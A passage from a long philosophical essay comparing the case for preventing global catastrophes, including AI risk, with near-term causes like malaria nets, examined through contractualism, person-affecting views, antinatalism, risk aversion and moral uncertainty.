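GiveWell's *Mass Distribution of Insecticide-Treated Nets (ITNs)* (2023) estimates that a young child in Uganda without a net has a 0.64% chance each year of dying from malaria and associated causes. A net cuts that risk by 51% for about two years, which lowers the child's chance of dying over that time by about 0.65 percentage points. The estimates in GiveWell's *Malaria Consortium — ITN Campaign in Ondo State, Nigeria, 2025* (2025) imply almost the same figure. For the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC), GiveWell's *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC* gives a higher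 death rate of 0.88% and a reduction of 24% to 56%, depending on location.

| Decision | Cut in one person's risk of death | As odds |
|---|---|---|
| Net for a young child in Uganda, over two years | 0.65 points | 1 in 150 |
| Net for a young child in the DRC, per year of protection | 0.2–0.5 points | 1 in 470 to 1 in 200 |
| $400 billion package, if it cuts global risk by 0.5 points | 0.28 points | 1 in 360 |
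| $400 billion package, if it cuts global risk by 0.1 points | 0.055 points | 1 in 1,800 |
| $5,000 donation to AI safety | 0.0000004 points | 1 in 240 million |

The figures for nets are uncertain too. According to GiveWell's *Footnotes for “Our Largest Grant To Date”*, a survey of rural, high-malaria areas of the DRC found that under-five mortality was 1.3 percentage points lower among children born in the year after a net campaign, with a margin of error from 2.8 points lower to 0.3 points higher. But the Ugandan child's claim is about 1.6 million times as strong as anyone's claim to the $5,000 donation, and no plausible error in the figures for nets would close that gap.

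The gap is much smaller for the package. On the low estimate, the child's claim to a net is about 12 times as strong as one American's claim to the package. On the estimate Shulman and Thornley prefer, it is little more than twice as strong.

The size of the budget explains the difference. Every dollar spent on preventing a global catastrophe slightly lowers the risk to the same 8 billion people, so each person's claim grows with spending. Spending more on nets protects more children but doesn't strengthen each child's claim. At Impact List's rate, spending about $8 billion on AI safety would give everyone alive as large a benefit as a net gives a Ugandan child, if the last dollar achieved as much as the first.

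A million people who gave $8,000 each would achieve the same thing, yet each would be choosing wrongly if we judge the gifts one at a time. A reader of the Rethink Priorities post had a similar worry about climate change and war between great powers, where one person's contribution makes little difference. Contractualists could avoid this problem by judging what all the donors do together, but that would make the case for nets over AI safety much weaker.

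### A donor and a state face different choices

The US government would buy the package with its citizens' money, and might otherwise lower their taxes. On the cautious inputs, each American would get protection worth more than their share of the cost. If everyone valued it that highly, nobody would have an ex ante complaint against buying it. People who are very old, or too poor to pay an equal share, might have a complaint unless the government charged them less. With that adjustment, the package can pass a person-by-person test, which doesn't add up benefits across people.

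Reducing catastrophic risk is harder to justify to each person if the money could instead treat patients who will otherwise die. In Curran's example, a volcano has a 0.05% chance of erupting and killing all 10 million people in a city. A government can protect the city or pay for an expensive treatment that will save one man, Donald. Protecting the city saves 5,000 lives in expectation, but strict contractualism favours saving Donald. Protection lowers each resident's risk of death by 0.05 percentage points, which is almost the same as the package's benefit to each American on the low estimate.

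Curran agrees that governments should deal with such risks, and offers two ex post defences. A government that runs many projects to reduce them can expect at least one to save lives, so it can justify the whole programme to the people it will save. Some protections, such as earthquake-resistant buildings, also work reliably when disaster strikes, and the chance that they will eventually save someone grows over time. She thinks neither defence extends to the catastrophes that concern longtermists, because we have so little power to prevent those, however long we wait.

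That seems too pessimistic about pandemics. If one as bad as COVID-19 occurs about once a century, there is a 63% chance of at least one in the next hundred years, and vaccine factories built in advance would very probably save lives when it came. Curran thinks a strict contractualist would struggle to justify a programme with a 70% chance of saving lives, but one who accepts partial aggregation could justify it. Vaccine capacity comes close to that 70% chance. Measures aimed only at the worst disasters do not, since even on the better estimate the whole package has one chance in 200 of preventing a global catastrophe within the decade.

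A government that owed foreigners as much as its own citizens would also have to compare the package with nets in Africa. Rethink Priorities accepts that shared citizenship might strengthen a claim, but doubts that it could justify helping much better-off people at home before the poorest abroad. Citizenship would have to make an American's claim to the package 12 times as strong to match a Ugandan child's claim to a net on the low estimate, but only slightly more than twice as strong on the better estimate. A private donor who gives $5,000 would need to favour compatriots by a factor of over a million.

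### A billion dollars for one patient

One commenter on the Rethink Priorities post imagined a woman, Mary, who will die painfully of a rare disease unless somebody spends $1 billion on a cure. Americans could pay for it by giving about $3 each. No taxpayer's loss of $3 compares with Mary's death, so contractualism seems to require taxpayers to fund the cure. It also seems to favour curing Mary over buying malaria nets, because she is certain to die without the cure and a net lowers a child's risk of dying by less than one percentage point. At $5,500 per life saved, the same $1 billion would save about 180,000 people from malaria.

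Another reader described two missiles, of which we can stop only one. One will kill Bob, who is alone in a field, and the other will kill 1,000 of the many people who live in large cities. Ex ante, each city dweller faces a small risk and Bob faces certain death, so the view tells us to save Bob. The reader thought this was close to a decisive argument against the view.

Bob Fischer, who wrote the post with an anonymous collaborator, called the problem "bad but not a dealbreaker". He thinks every moral theory has horrible implications, and prefers to consult several theories and look for actions that most of them support. The post was meant to show what follows if contractualism is true. Readers who think it might be true have a reason not to spend everything on preventing extinction, even if they find its verdict on Mary absurd. Fischer also suggested using contractualism to choose among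 options that donors already take seriously, which are unlikely to include a billion-dollar cure.

He added that people have weaker claims to large sums than to small ones. This makes sense for a single donor, who would bear the whole cost, but each taxpayer would lose only $3. $1 billion seems too much for the taxpayers to spend on Mary mainly because it could save so many other people, but contractualists refuse to add up those people's claims.

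Fischer was more sympathetic to another reader's proposal to let all risks of death add up, however small. This would put the nets ahead of Mary, but the tiny risks to 8 billion people would also add up, which restores the case for preventing extinction. A contractualist could reply that a risk counts only if it is not too much smaller than the one it competes with. But Mary's claim is about 150 times as strong as a Ugandan child's claim to a net, while the child's claim is at most 12 times as strong as an American's claim to the package. So a rule that puts the nets ahead of Mary should also let the benefits of the package add up against the nets, and the choice between them would again depend on the cost per life saved.

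### Priority to the worse off

People who add up benefits may still think a benefit matters more when its recipient is worse off. In the formula for partial altruism, each person's weight would then depend on how badly their life is going instead of which group they belong to. Contractualists can also accept this principle, and Rethink Priorities notes that many who take the ex ante view think a person's poor prospects strengthen their claim. Bostrom used the same idea to argue for launching superintelligence sooner.

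The principle favours malaria nets, because a child who dies of malaria at two has lived far fewer years than most of the people a global catastrophe would kill. In the DRC, about one child in 12 dies before the age of five, and Coefficient Giving reports that GiveWell attributes more than half of those deaths to malaria.

But catastrophe prevention protects these children too, which limits how much the extra weight favours nets. Suppose that a tenth of humanity is as badly off as they are, that a catastrophe would kill rich and poor alike, and that saving one of the worst off counts three times as much as saving anyone else. Nets then become three times as valuable and catastrophe prevention 1.2 times as valuable, so nets gain by a factor of 2.5 relative to catastrophe prevention. This factor can't exceed ten, however large the extra weight, because a tenth of the people saved from the catastrophe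 get the same weight.

A factor of ten is enough to reverse many close comparisons. It would not make nets better than AI safety on the most optimistic estimates, which put the cost of AI safety at $150 per life saved, about a 37th of the cost with nets. If the true cost is $1,500, priority to the worse off could make nets the better choice. That priority also strengthens the case for emergency food, which would mostly save the poor.

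Curran grants that the principle might weaken her argument if future people face very large risks, because people who can expect to be badly off have stronger claims to even a small improvement. The same applies to people alive now. If everyone had a 10% chance of dying in a catastrophe within ten years, the top of the range estimated earlier, the average person's risk would be similar to a Congolese child's one-in-12 risk of dying before age five. But the child would face both risks, and so would still be worse off.

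## Do duties, virtues and ties to humanity's past and future add reasons?

Billions of people alive today will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly and before their time. In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen suggests that extinction differs mainly in that nobody outlives them. People can care about that difference without counting the future lives at stake. Caring about it might give them reason to make some effort to prevent catastrophe, to make a large effort, or to put prevention ahead of other causes.

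In *The Precipice*, Ord describes five grounds for protecting humanity:

- **The present:** a catastrophe would kill or harm the people alive at the time.
- **The future:** it would destroy everything humanity might become.
- **The past:** it would fail the generations who built what we inherited.
- **Civilisational virtue:** running such risks shows a lack of patience, prudence and wisdom.
- **Cosmic significance:** humans may be the only beings who can understand the universe and steer it towards what is good or just.

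Only the reason based on humanity's future depends on how large that future is. By the estimates given earlier, the harm to the present generation justifies a large effort by governments. It also justifies donors giving priority to a few projects, if optimistic guesses about those projects' effects are right.

### Debts to the past

About 100 billion people have lived and died, and Ord thinks we owe them nearly everything we have. A generation that let civilisation end would break their trust and fail to do for later generations what earlier ones did for it. It would also lose every temple, poem and tradition it inherited. *Ethics of existential risk* traces the idea to Edmund Burke, who in 1790 described a partnership between the living, the dead and the unborn.

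Kaczmarek and Beard try to derive a duty from this. Suppose a doctor gives her life to develop a vaccine because she reasonably expects it to let others wipe out a disease. No one could have demanded this of her. If others then don't bother to do so, Kaczmarek and Beard think they wrong her. In the same way, we would wrong people who made grave sacrifices for humanity's long-term future if we let humanity die out.

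Finneron-Burns (2021), in *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness*, replies that it is unclear what it means to realise the benefits of a sacrifice. If the vaccine has already saved millions of people, the benefits of the doctor's sacrifice have arguably been realised, even if humanity later dies out. Finneron-Burns also objects that the argument assumes, without support, that people benefit from being brought into existence.

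Gratitude to the dead supports some effort to prevent catastrophes, but it doesn't favour this over other causes. Many of the dead who made sacrifices wanted to end disease or poverty, so a donor who buys mosquito nets is also continuing their work.

### Virtue and cosmic significance

Ord judges humanity's virtues by treating it as a single agent with a character. But separate states and companies make humanity's decisions, and each can act prudently by its own standards while competition between them leads towards disaster.

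We also can't tell from prudence alone how much to spend, since people can buy too much insurance as well as too little. US spending on biosecurity looks imprudent, but only because it falls so far short of what the government's own cost-benefit test might justify. Virtue therefore supports whatever effort the other reasons justify, and gives us grounds to criticise leaders who do less.

Cosmic significance could justify doing more to prevent extinction. If humans are the only rational beings in the universe, their extinction would end all understanding and all moral choice. Someone who gives this great weight might put preventing extinction ahead of every other cause. However, 10,000 survivors who rebuilt civilisation would preserve what matters on this view as well as 8 billion people would, so it supports building refuges over measures that would save most people alive today. This reason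 would also largely disappear if intelligent life exists elsewhere, or if AI systems that could reason and act morally replaced humanity. People who are partial to humans would still want humans to survive in those cases.

### A stake in what happens after one's death

Scheffler (2012) argues that much of what living people value would lose its point if humanity were about to end. He makes the argument in *The Afterlife*, lectures that became the book *Death and the Afterlife*. By "afterlife" he means that other people live on after one's own death.

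In Scheffler's doomsday scenario, you live a normal lifespan, but an asteroid destroys the Earth 30 days after you die. In his infertility scenario, nobody has had a baby for more than 25 years and the last generation is growing old. Nobody dies early in the infertility scenario, so fear for loved ones can't explain why it would dismay us. Scheffler thinks people would lose confidence in the value of much of what they do. Bioethics Today's *The Importance of the Collective Afterlife for Human Values* lists medical research, political activism and environmental protection among the activities at risk, and possibly art, philosophy and the pleasures of food and sex.

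By contrast, few people despair because everyone now alive will eventually die. Scheffler infers that, in this respect, it matters more to us that strangers will be born in the future than that we or the people we love survive.

Reviewing the book in Boston Review, the philosopher Mark Johnston doubts this comparison. We can't value anything without oxygen, but that doesn't make oxygen matter more to us than our children. A fairer test would be a choice between a bomb killing everyone you love within the hour and a future in which they live normal lives but humanity ends after the last of them dies. Johnston would also adjust the numbers so that the test doesn't favour the unborn simply because there are more of them, and he admits he doesn't know how he would choose.

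A partial altruist doesn't need to win that argument, because Scheffler has found a self-regarding reason to want humanity to survive, as Susan Wolf and Harry Frankfurt pointed out in their commentaries on his lectures. Even someone who gives future people no weight therefore has a reason to care about a disaster that strikes after their own death. Calculations based on deaths among the living count such a disaster as zero. If it took away a tenth of the value of each living person's remaining years, the total loss by Lewis's figures would be about 25 billion life-years, a tenth of what people would lose if everyone died tomorrow. The true share could be far smaller for people who mainly value things that don't depend on the future.

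A sudden catastrophe would give nobody time to lose heart. Scheffler answers by imagining a powerful being who could either restore humanity's future or give us a drug that makes us falsely believe humanity has one. Most people would want the real future, which suggests that they think the worth of their activities depends on humanity actually surviving. This argument is more convincing for someone researching a cure that will take 50 years than for a nurse whose patients recover this week.

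Johnston's other objection is that each person may need humanity to last only a few generations beyond their own death, which limits how far into the future Scheffler's argument applies. Handfield similarly thinks the main reasons to prolong the species will come from the attachments and projects of the last few generations. Scheffler's argument therefore strengthens the case for a large effort against dangers in this century and the next. It doesn't show that this effort should take priority over causes that save living people directly, because a life that has lost some of its point is usually still much better than an early death.

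### Is humanity worth preserving for its own sake?

Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, argues that humanity has "final value", meaning that it is valuable for its own sake. He points to human language, reason, moral sensitivity, art, science and sense of history. On his view, the right response to something with final value is to want it to last and flourish, which doesn't require wanting as much of it as possible. Frick can therefore explain why it would be worse for trillions of people to live all at once and then die out than for the same number to live over a much longer period, whereas someone who only adds up happy lives would judge the two outcomes equally good.

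In *‘Humanity’*, Finneron-Burns finds an ambiguity in Frick's claim that humanity has final value. We can treasure the Great Sphinx of Giza without wanting more sphinxes, but humans die, so humanity lasts only if people keep having children. If the final value belongs to individual humans, we can respect them fully and still let the species end. If it belongs to humanity as a whole, Frick must explain what that whole is and how many people it needs.

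She compares humanity to a forest, which survives only if new trees replace the old. The comparison supports Frick's argument, since people who value a forest have reason to keep planting trees but not to cover a continent with them. But a forest that burns and grows back has still survived, so Frick's argument adds little reason to prevent a catastrophe that leaves enough survivors for humanity to recover.

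Fanciullo (2024), in *Why prevent human extinction?*, raises a different problem. Suppose there will be only 1,000 future people, of whom 501 have lives barely not worth living and 499 have lives barely worth living. Counting only their welfare, this future is slightly worse than extinction. If humanity's own value makes this future better than extinction, that value makes up for people's bad lives, which Fanciullo finds implausible. If it doesn't, Frick needs a principled reason why humanity's value stops counting at that point. This is a real difficulty, but it arises only when future lives are on balance bad or close to it. Frick's reason could still count in favour of a future in which most people live well.

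In a note to *On the survival of humanity*, Frick takes no stand on how strong this reason is. The reason therefore supports some effort, but anyone who wants to justify more has to argue that it is stronger. For comparison, people spend a good deal on preserving great monuments but would rarely let many people die to save one.

### Whom would extinction wrong?

In *What's wrong with human extinction?*, Finneron-Burns (2017) considers four reasons extinction might be wrong: it would prevent millions of births, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and traumatise them. As a contractualist, she accepts only the last two, because these are harms to particular people who could object.

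On this account, if everyone freely chose to have no children and nobody minded, humanity could die out without anyone being wronged. Someone who caused an engineered pandemic would wrong everyone it killed. Someone who made the whole world infertile would also wrong the living, and the wrong would be very serious if Scheffler is right about the despair that would follow.

Beard and Kaczmarek (2020), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, disagree with Finneron-Burns about people who are never born. They argue that if a good life has value for the person who lives it, it must serve some interest of that person, and that we overlook this interest when we consider a world where the person never exists. Finneron-Burns can answer that nobody in such a world has the interest. The economist Partha Dasgupta imagines a choice between saving a dying person and creating someone new who will have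 just as many happy years. Many people feel a stronger reason to save the existing person, which suggests that possible people have weaker claims than actual ones but doesn't prove that they have none.

Finneron-Burns's account gives no reason to reduce risk beyond the harm that living people would suffer. How much effort it supports therefore depends on the same person-by-person comparison as before, which supports a large government programme much more strongly than a small donation.

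### Parents, children and the near future

Family ties can extend concern well beyond the people alive now. Suppose that a woman aged 30 has a daughter in 2026, and that every woman in the family has a daughter at 30 and lives to 84. The woman will know her granddaughter, who will be born in 2056 and live until 2140. The granddaughter will know a granddaughter of her own, who will live until 2200. Each woman therefore has reason to care about how the world goes in the 60 years after her own death, even if she doesn't care about strangers.

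How much the distant links count depends on how quickly concern fades. Suppose everyone has two children, and the woman gives each child half the weight she gives herself, each grandchild a quarter, and so on. Her two children together then count for as much as she does, and so do her four grandchildren and every later generation. Over thousands of generations, her partiality therefore leads back to something like longtermism. If she instead gives each descendant a quarter of the weight she gives that descendant's parent, all her descendants together count for only as much as she does. Most people seem to care so little about remote descendants that their concern probably fades faster than their descendants multiply.

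Beard and Kaczmarek, in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*, defend favouring nearer generations. A pure time preference means giving well-being less weight because it comes later, apart from any effect of people becoming richer. Beard and Kaczmarek discuss four grounds for it:

- **Special duties:** people owe more to family, fellow citizens and those they work with, and these ties weaken over time. Mogensen extends this to whole generations, since the next generation are collectively our children.
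- **Equality:** later people will probably be better off, so it may be unfair to ask poorer people to make sacrifices for them now.
- **Contingency:** future people may never exist, either because humanity dies out or because different choices lead to different births.
- **Overlapping concern:** people who share moral burdens may owe each other more. Beard and Kaczmarek accept this only when people are working together on a common project.

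They add an argument about who can help whom. Imagine injured miners trapped in two shafts, A and B, joined by a tunnel that rescuers can crawl through only from A to B. Each rescuer in A can help one person. Miners in B can get help from rescuers in either shaft, but miners in A depend entirely on rescuers in A. If every rescuer cared equally about everyone, the miners in A would get less care overall. People alive today are like the miners in A, because nobody in the future can come back to help them.

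Beard and Kaczmarek argue that this partiality probably does not weaken the case for reducing existential risk. It greatly reduces our obligation to make the distant future slightly better, but we still have strong reason to ensure that there is a future and that it isn't miserable. They add that if a catastrophe would leave later people worse off than us, concern for equality favours helping them.

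They are right about the ranking of different ways to help the future, but wrong to call the loss of weight "relatively small". If 8 billion people were alive at any time for the next million years, they would live 8 quadrillion life-years. With a time preference of 1% a year, those count for only about 800 billion, or 10,000 times less, so the future no longer overwhelms every other cause. But that is still between three and four times what the people alive now would lose, so the future adds to the case even for someone this partial, provided they see value in new people existing.

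Parents' duties to their own children give them a stronger reason to support government action than to donate. A single gift to AI safety reduces a child's risk of death so little that a parent would probably protect the child better by buying a safer car. The $400 billion package would reduce that risk far more, so parents have good reason to want a large government effort.

### Creating a risk and failing to reduce one

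People also have a duty not to expose others to grave danger without their consent. This duty can't forbid every risk, because that would rule out driving, which always slightly endangers pedestrians. But drivers follow rules that most people accept, and pedestrians benefit from roads too. Suppose a company launched an AI system with a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone. That single decision would expose each person on Earth to about the same risk of death as an American faces from car accidents over ten years, and if the launch went wrong, nobody would be left to compensate.

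Those who create a risk can't discharge their duty to guard against it by saving lives elsewhere. Imagine a laboratory that skips $100 million of safety measures and spends the money on mosquito nets. The nets save about 18,000 lives, while the missing precautions create a 1 in 1,000 chance of an outbreak that kills 10 million people, or 10,000 expected deaths. More people live in expectation, but everyone the laboratory endangered can still complain that it had no right to risk their lives. For the laboratory, preventing an outbreak takes priority over other causes.

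A bystander has only a duty to rescue, which depends on how much sacrifice it requires and on who else can help. Beard and Kaczmarek illustrate this with two more mineshafts, one where either of two miners can save a third, and another where 200 miners can each save one of 100 others. The duty seems stronger for the two, because if one refuses, only the other can make the rescue. By this reasoning, governments with nuclear weapons and researchers with rare skills have a stronger duty to reduce the risk than a typical donor, whom millions of others could replace. The present generation as a whole resembles the two miners, since nobody born later can prevent a catastrophe this decade.

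Nobody created the danger from asteroids, so only the duty to rescue applies to it. Few people are pure bystanders to the dangers from nuclear weapons and AI. Taxpayers in nuclear states pay for the warheads, and investors and customers fund the race to build more powerful AI. Each person's share of the responsibility is tiny, but it gives them a reason to press for safer policies even if they have no duty to donate.

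## Which moral views do not support it?

Someone who cares only about art has a reason to prevent human extinction, because nobody would be left to enjoy it. In *Existential risk as common cause*, Leech (2018) extends this argument to almost any value. If something is good in itself, and extinction would destroy it and prevent any more of it, lowering the risk of extinction is good. Leech borrows a list of more than a hundred values that meet these conditions, including friendship, justice, adventure, punctuality and greed.

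### From "good" to "most important"

Leech admits that this conclusion is modest. To put prevention first, people must also believe that extinction is fairly likely fairly soon and that they can do something about it. Leech expects prevention to beat direct work because one lifetime of promoting art could hardly outweigh all the art of the future, and that reasoning gives future lives real weight.

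If only the art that living people enjoy counts, the case for reducing catastrophic risk depends on how much it costs to save a life. Impact List's estimate for AI safety implies about $150 per life saved, and each person saved could go on enjoying art. Spending the same money on concerts could hardly do as much. Shulman and Thornley's package costs $16,000 per life saved on their better estimate. At that price, music lessons might be a better use of the money, since it would buy someone years of them.

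Leech lists people who can ignore the argument, including egoists, who would gain from prevention but can leave others to pay for it, and people who are far more than 99% sure that nothing can be done. Even that much confidence may not be enough to justify ignoring it. By Ord's estimates the risk from AI is about 1% per decade, so the $10 billion for AI safety would pass the US government's test if it had a 0.2% chance of removing that risk.

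### Views on which existence is bad

A commenter on Leech's post pointed out that its argument could also favour extinction for anyone who cares mainly about ending cruelty, injustice and pain, since extinction would end all three.

Antinatalists think it is wrong to bring people into existence. The philosopher David Benatar argues that the absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to benefit, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if someone is deprived of it. He concludes that any life that contains some pain is worse than never existing, because its pleasures don't count as an advantage.

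Mogensen finds a flaw in the last step, which assumes that something bad plus something neutral must be bad overall. Suppose a life has two periods, each with a mild pleasure worth 1. Benatar accepts that this life is no worse than never existing. A life with great happiness worth 5 in the first period and mild pain worth −1 in the second seems better than that life, so it can't be worse than never existing either. To avoid this result, Benatar would have to deny that pain is ever worth bearing for the sake of greater happiness.

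Benatar objects to births but doesn't advocate killing. He thinks that beings who already exist have an interest in going on living, and he wants humanity to die out by having no more children. So even if he is right, an antinatalist can condemn a war that kills 5 billion people as strongly as anyone else. The war also wouldn't achieve the antinatalist's aim if the survivors had children. But someone who simply added up the harms of births and deaths might welcome a war that killed everyone, because the births it prevented would eventually outnumber the deaths. Antinatalists need a separate rule against killing to avoid that conclusion.

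Strong negative utilitarians want to minimise suffering and think no amount of happiness can make up for it. In 1958 the philosopher R. N. Smart objected that, on this view, they should welcome a weapon that killed everybody instantly and painlessly. Mogensen replies that this follows only if the weapon also killed every other creature that can suffer, since human extinction alone might not reduce suffering overall.

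Real catastrophes are very different from Smart's weapon. Starvation is slow, and if 3 billion people survived a nuclear winter, they would suffer more than they do now. Negative utilitarians therefore have strong reasons to prevent disasters that humanity would survive. It is harder for them to justify preventing extinction, even when it is painful, because a few terrible months might involve less suffering than all the generations that would otherwise follow. Häyry's *Exit Duty Generator* (2023) revises the theory. He hopes humanity will die out, but only through free and informed choices.

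Few philosophers now defend the strong version. On a milder view, a year of agony is ten times as bad as an ordinary year is good. The early deaths of billions of people would still be a disaster on this view, and there would be extra reason to prevent the most painful deaths.

Some deep ecologists, who value nature for its own sake, might also welcome human extinction. Leech points out that they should still oppose anything that would end all life. But an engineered pandemic would probably spare most other species, since pathogens seldom spread between distantly related animals. However, a commenter noted that the brightening sun will kill the remaining plants and animals in 500 million to 1 billion years unless someone shields the Earth, which only humans might be able to do.

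### If death does not harm the dead

The ancient Greek philosopher Epicurus held that death does not harm us, because once we are dead we no longer exist. Most philosophers disagree, usually because they think death harms people by depriving them of the good life they would otherwise have had, even though they never experience the loss.

An Epicurean, who holds that death does not harm the person who dies, would reject most of the case for prevention that counts lives or life-years. Suppose a catastrophe killed 5 billion people after each had suffered for three months. The victims would suffer for 1.25 billion years and lose about 160 billion years of life, by Lewis's figures. If a year of suffering is as bad as an ordinary year is good, the Epicurean counts less than 1% of the combined harm from suffering and lost life.

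An Epicurean must also count the harm to survivors, who would lose their families and live for years in a ruined world. On this view, a catastrophe that left 3 billion people grieving and hungry would be much worse than instant extinction. An Epicurean still has good reason to prevent nuclear war, but less reason to worry about an AI system that might kill everyone quickly.

Mosquito nets also lose most of their value on this view, since they mainly prevent deaths. An Epicurean donor would probably do better to pay for pain relief or treatment for depression.

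### Duties to people close by

Leech's "parochialists" believe their duty to help people close to them outweighs any duty to distant strangers, however many there are. But a global catastrophe would kill people close to them too, so they have good reason to want the government to buy the $400 billion package. A parent who spends every evening caring for a disabled son has no comparable reason to campaign for it.

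In *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, Lifland doubts that concern for oneself or one's family could justify a career in AI safety. People with only those concerns would probably do better to enjoy the time they have. He also finds it odd to care equally about everyone alive but ignore future people, since the reasons for ignoring future people seem to apply to distant strangers too. Partial altruists can answer that they never claimed to weigh all living people equally, and that even a small weight for each stranger is enough to support the package.

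### Honouring life without maximising it

Leech thinks many Kantians, Aristotelians and religious people can escape the common-cause argument, because they honour what they value without having to produce as much of it as possible. The philosopher Philip Pettit distinguishes honouring a value from promoting it. Someone who honours honesty doesn't lie, even if one lie would stop ten other people from lying, whereas someone who promotes honesty would tell the lie.

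People who honour human life must still not start a nuclear war, release a pathogen or launch an AI system that endangers everyone. This rules out much of what causes the risk, and it binds governments and companies however they spend their money. But people with this view, like contractualists, may refuse to rank charities by the number of lives saved.

Leech suggests that they could see prevention as a form of generosity or care for others. The philosopher Theron Pummer goes further and claims that any minimally plausible ethics of this kind requires some promotion. Leech is sceptical, but Pummer seems right about easy cases. Someone who walks past a drowning child does not honour life just because they didn't push the child in. This supports a duty to do something about serious dangers but leaves people free to choose between preventing pandemics and, say, running a hospice.

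Some Christians trust that God won't let humanity die out, and one of them argued in the comments that this should make them less concerned about extinction. It's a weaker reason to worry less about a disaster that kills billions, since God's promise after the Flood has not prevented plagues, famines or wars.

### Might a cautious person prefer extinction?

A longer future could be happy or miserable. Pettigrew (2022) argues in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* that people who count the whole future and dislike risk might therefore prefer humanity to end soon.

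He begins with a birdwatcher who enjoys every new species equally. At one reserve she is sure to see 49, and at another she has a 50% chance of seeing 100 and a 50% chance of seeing none. The second reserve offers 50 on average, but choosing the first seems perfectly rational. Pettigrew uses a theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak that allows this choice by giving extra weight to worse outcomes. The weight of an outcome is

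R(chance of doing at least that well) − R(chance of doing better)

If R(p) = p, this is the ordinary probability. Pettigrew's moderately cautious person uses R(p) = p<sup>1.5</sup>, so they value a 50% chance of 100 birds about as much as 35 birds for certain.

He then imagines four futures and measures their value in years of extremely happy life. The last column follows from his formula.

| Future | Value | Probability | Weight for a cautious person |
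|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10<sup>19</sup> | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 32 million |
| Middling | 10<sup>11</sup> | about 99% | 98.5% |
| Extinction within a century | 10<sup>4</sup> | 1% | 1.5% |
| Long and miserable | −10<sup>19</sup> | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 6.7 million |

A donation that lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000 makes the other three futures more likely in proportion. It is worth about a billion years of extremely happy life by ordinary probabilities. But for the cautious person, it adds about three times as much weight to the miserable future as to the happy one, which makes the overall prospect worse. They should instead give to Pettigrew's imaginary Quiet End Foundation, which works towards a painless end for humanity.

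Pettigrew finds that this result holds whatever the initial chance of extinction. But it depends heavily on the value of the middling future, which is by far the most likely one. He values it at only ten years of extremely happy life for 10 billion people. If it were worth ten times as much, the same cautious person should want to prevent extinction. To be worth that much, the middling future would only have to last 10,000 years, with each year of life a hundredth as good as an extremely happy one.

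When only living people count, the argument has almost no force. Living people would gain about as much from a middling future as from a happy one, because either would let them live out their lives, and any misery could last only as long as they do. Suppose the choice is between a painless death for everyone now and a future that is either ordinary or miserable. At Pettigrew's level of caution, death is better only if the chance of misery is above 37%, or above 6% if a miserable year is ten times as bad as an ordinary year is good. Pettigrew's own figure for that chance is 1 in 10 million. Dying in a catastrophe is one of the worst outcomes for living people, so caution usually gives them more reason to prevent it.

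Pettigrew also argues that donors who don't mind risk should choose cautiously on behalf of others. He imagines eight roped climbers whose leader can't consult the rest before a dangerous stretch. Three would want to turn back, and Pettigrew thinks the leader should do so even though the majority would go on. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, offer a simpler explanation, that the leader should not expose people to serious harm without their consent. That principle also forbids imposing extinction on people who want to live.

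They also doubt that hastening extinction would work as intended. The founder of the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement expects to fail, because everyone would have to stop having children, with no accidental pregnancies. The realistic methods are war, engineered disease and reckless AI development, all of which could leave survivors in the kind of misery that worries Pettigrew. Anyone who fears such a future could work against permanent dictatorship instead. Pettigrew is unsure what to conclude, and says he doesn't want readers to change where they donate.

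### Being unsure which view is right

Few people are certain of any of these views. They can account for this doubt by multiplying what is at stake on each view by their confidence in it. Suppose someone is 99% sure that only the 8 billion people alive now count, and 1% sure that 100 trillion future people count equally. The future people then count for as much as 1 trillion living people, so the choice depends mainly on a view this person almost rejects. But if they are also 1% sure that the future would be as bad as the other view takes it to be good, the two cancel out and the choice again depends on the people alive now. The result therefore depends on very low levels of confidence that nobody can state reliably.

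Leech mentions an alternative, the parliamentary model, in which each view gets delegates in proportion to one's confidence in it and the delegates bargain. Nearly all the delegates would vote to protect billions of people from violent deaths. Far fewer would vote for a refuge that saved only enough people to restart civilisation. They would disagree more about a private donation, and might split the money between catastrophe prevention, malaria nets and local causes. Mogensen notes that some philosophers deny that moral uncertainty should affect our choices at all.

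Leech initially expected the common-cause argument to be stronger for people who are unsure what is valuable, but later withdrew the claim. The argument covers doubts about which goods to promote, but people may also doubt whether they have to promote anything.

### Suspicious agreement

In *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, Lifland calls it a "suspicious convergence" when people recommend the same work whether future people count as much as present people or not at all. The best option by one standard is seldom the best by a very different one. People who already work on existential risk and conclude that it should come first on every moral view may have looked only for arguments that support their work. Leech, who also favours the work, shares this worry.

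*Convergence thesis between longtermism and neartermism* gives ten short arguments that agreement between the two views would not be surprising. For example, politicians often look only about two years ahead, so they neglect most of the lives of people already born as well as future generations. Detailed plans rarely cover more than 25 years, so a plan for the next century may look much like one for the next trillion years. A commenter replied that short-sighted politics shows only that governments have the wrong priorities, not that longtermists and neartermists should have the same ones. The post's author concedes that the case feels "a bit contrived".

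It is much less suspicious for people with different moral views to agree that prevention is worth its cost than to agree that it is the best cause. Art lovers, parents and most antinatalists have reasons to oppose the violent deaths of billions of people, but they don't have to rank preventing those deaths above everything else they could do. Even for someone who cares about all living people equally, whether prevention is the best cause depends on uncertain estimates of cost.

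## What changes if future generations are left out?

Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Almost everyone ranks them in that order, from best to worst. Parfit thought the step from 99% to 100% was worse than the step from peace to 99%, but he predicted that most people would disagree.

Someone who counts only the living has to disagree, because with 8 billion people alive, the first step kills 7.92 billion and the second kills 80 million. The second step is about as deadly as the Second World War, but it accounts for only 1% of the total deaths. A longtermist who expects the survivors to rebuild civilisation also counts the loss of all their descendants in the second step. If there would be 100 trillion descendants, the second step is by that count more than 12,000 times as bad as the first.

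### What most people think

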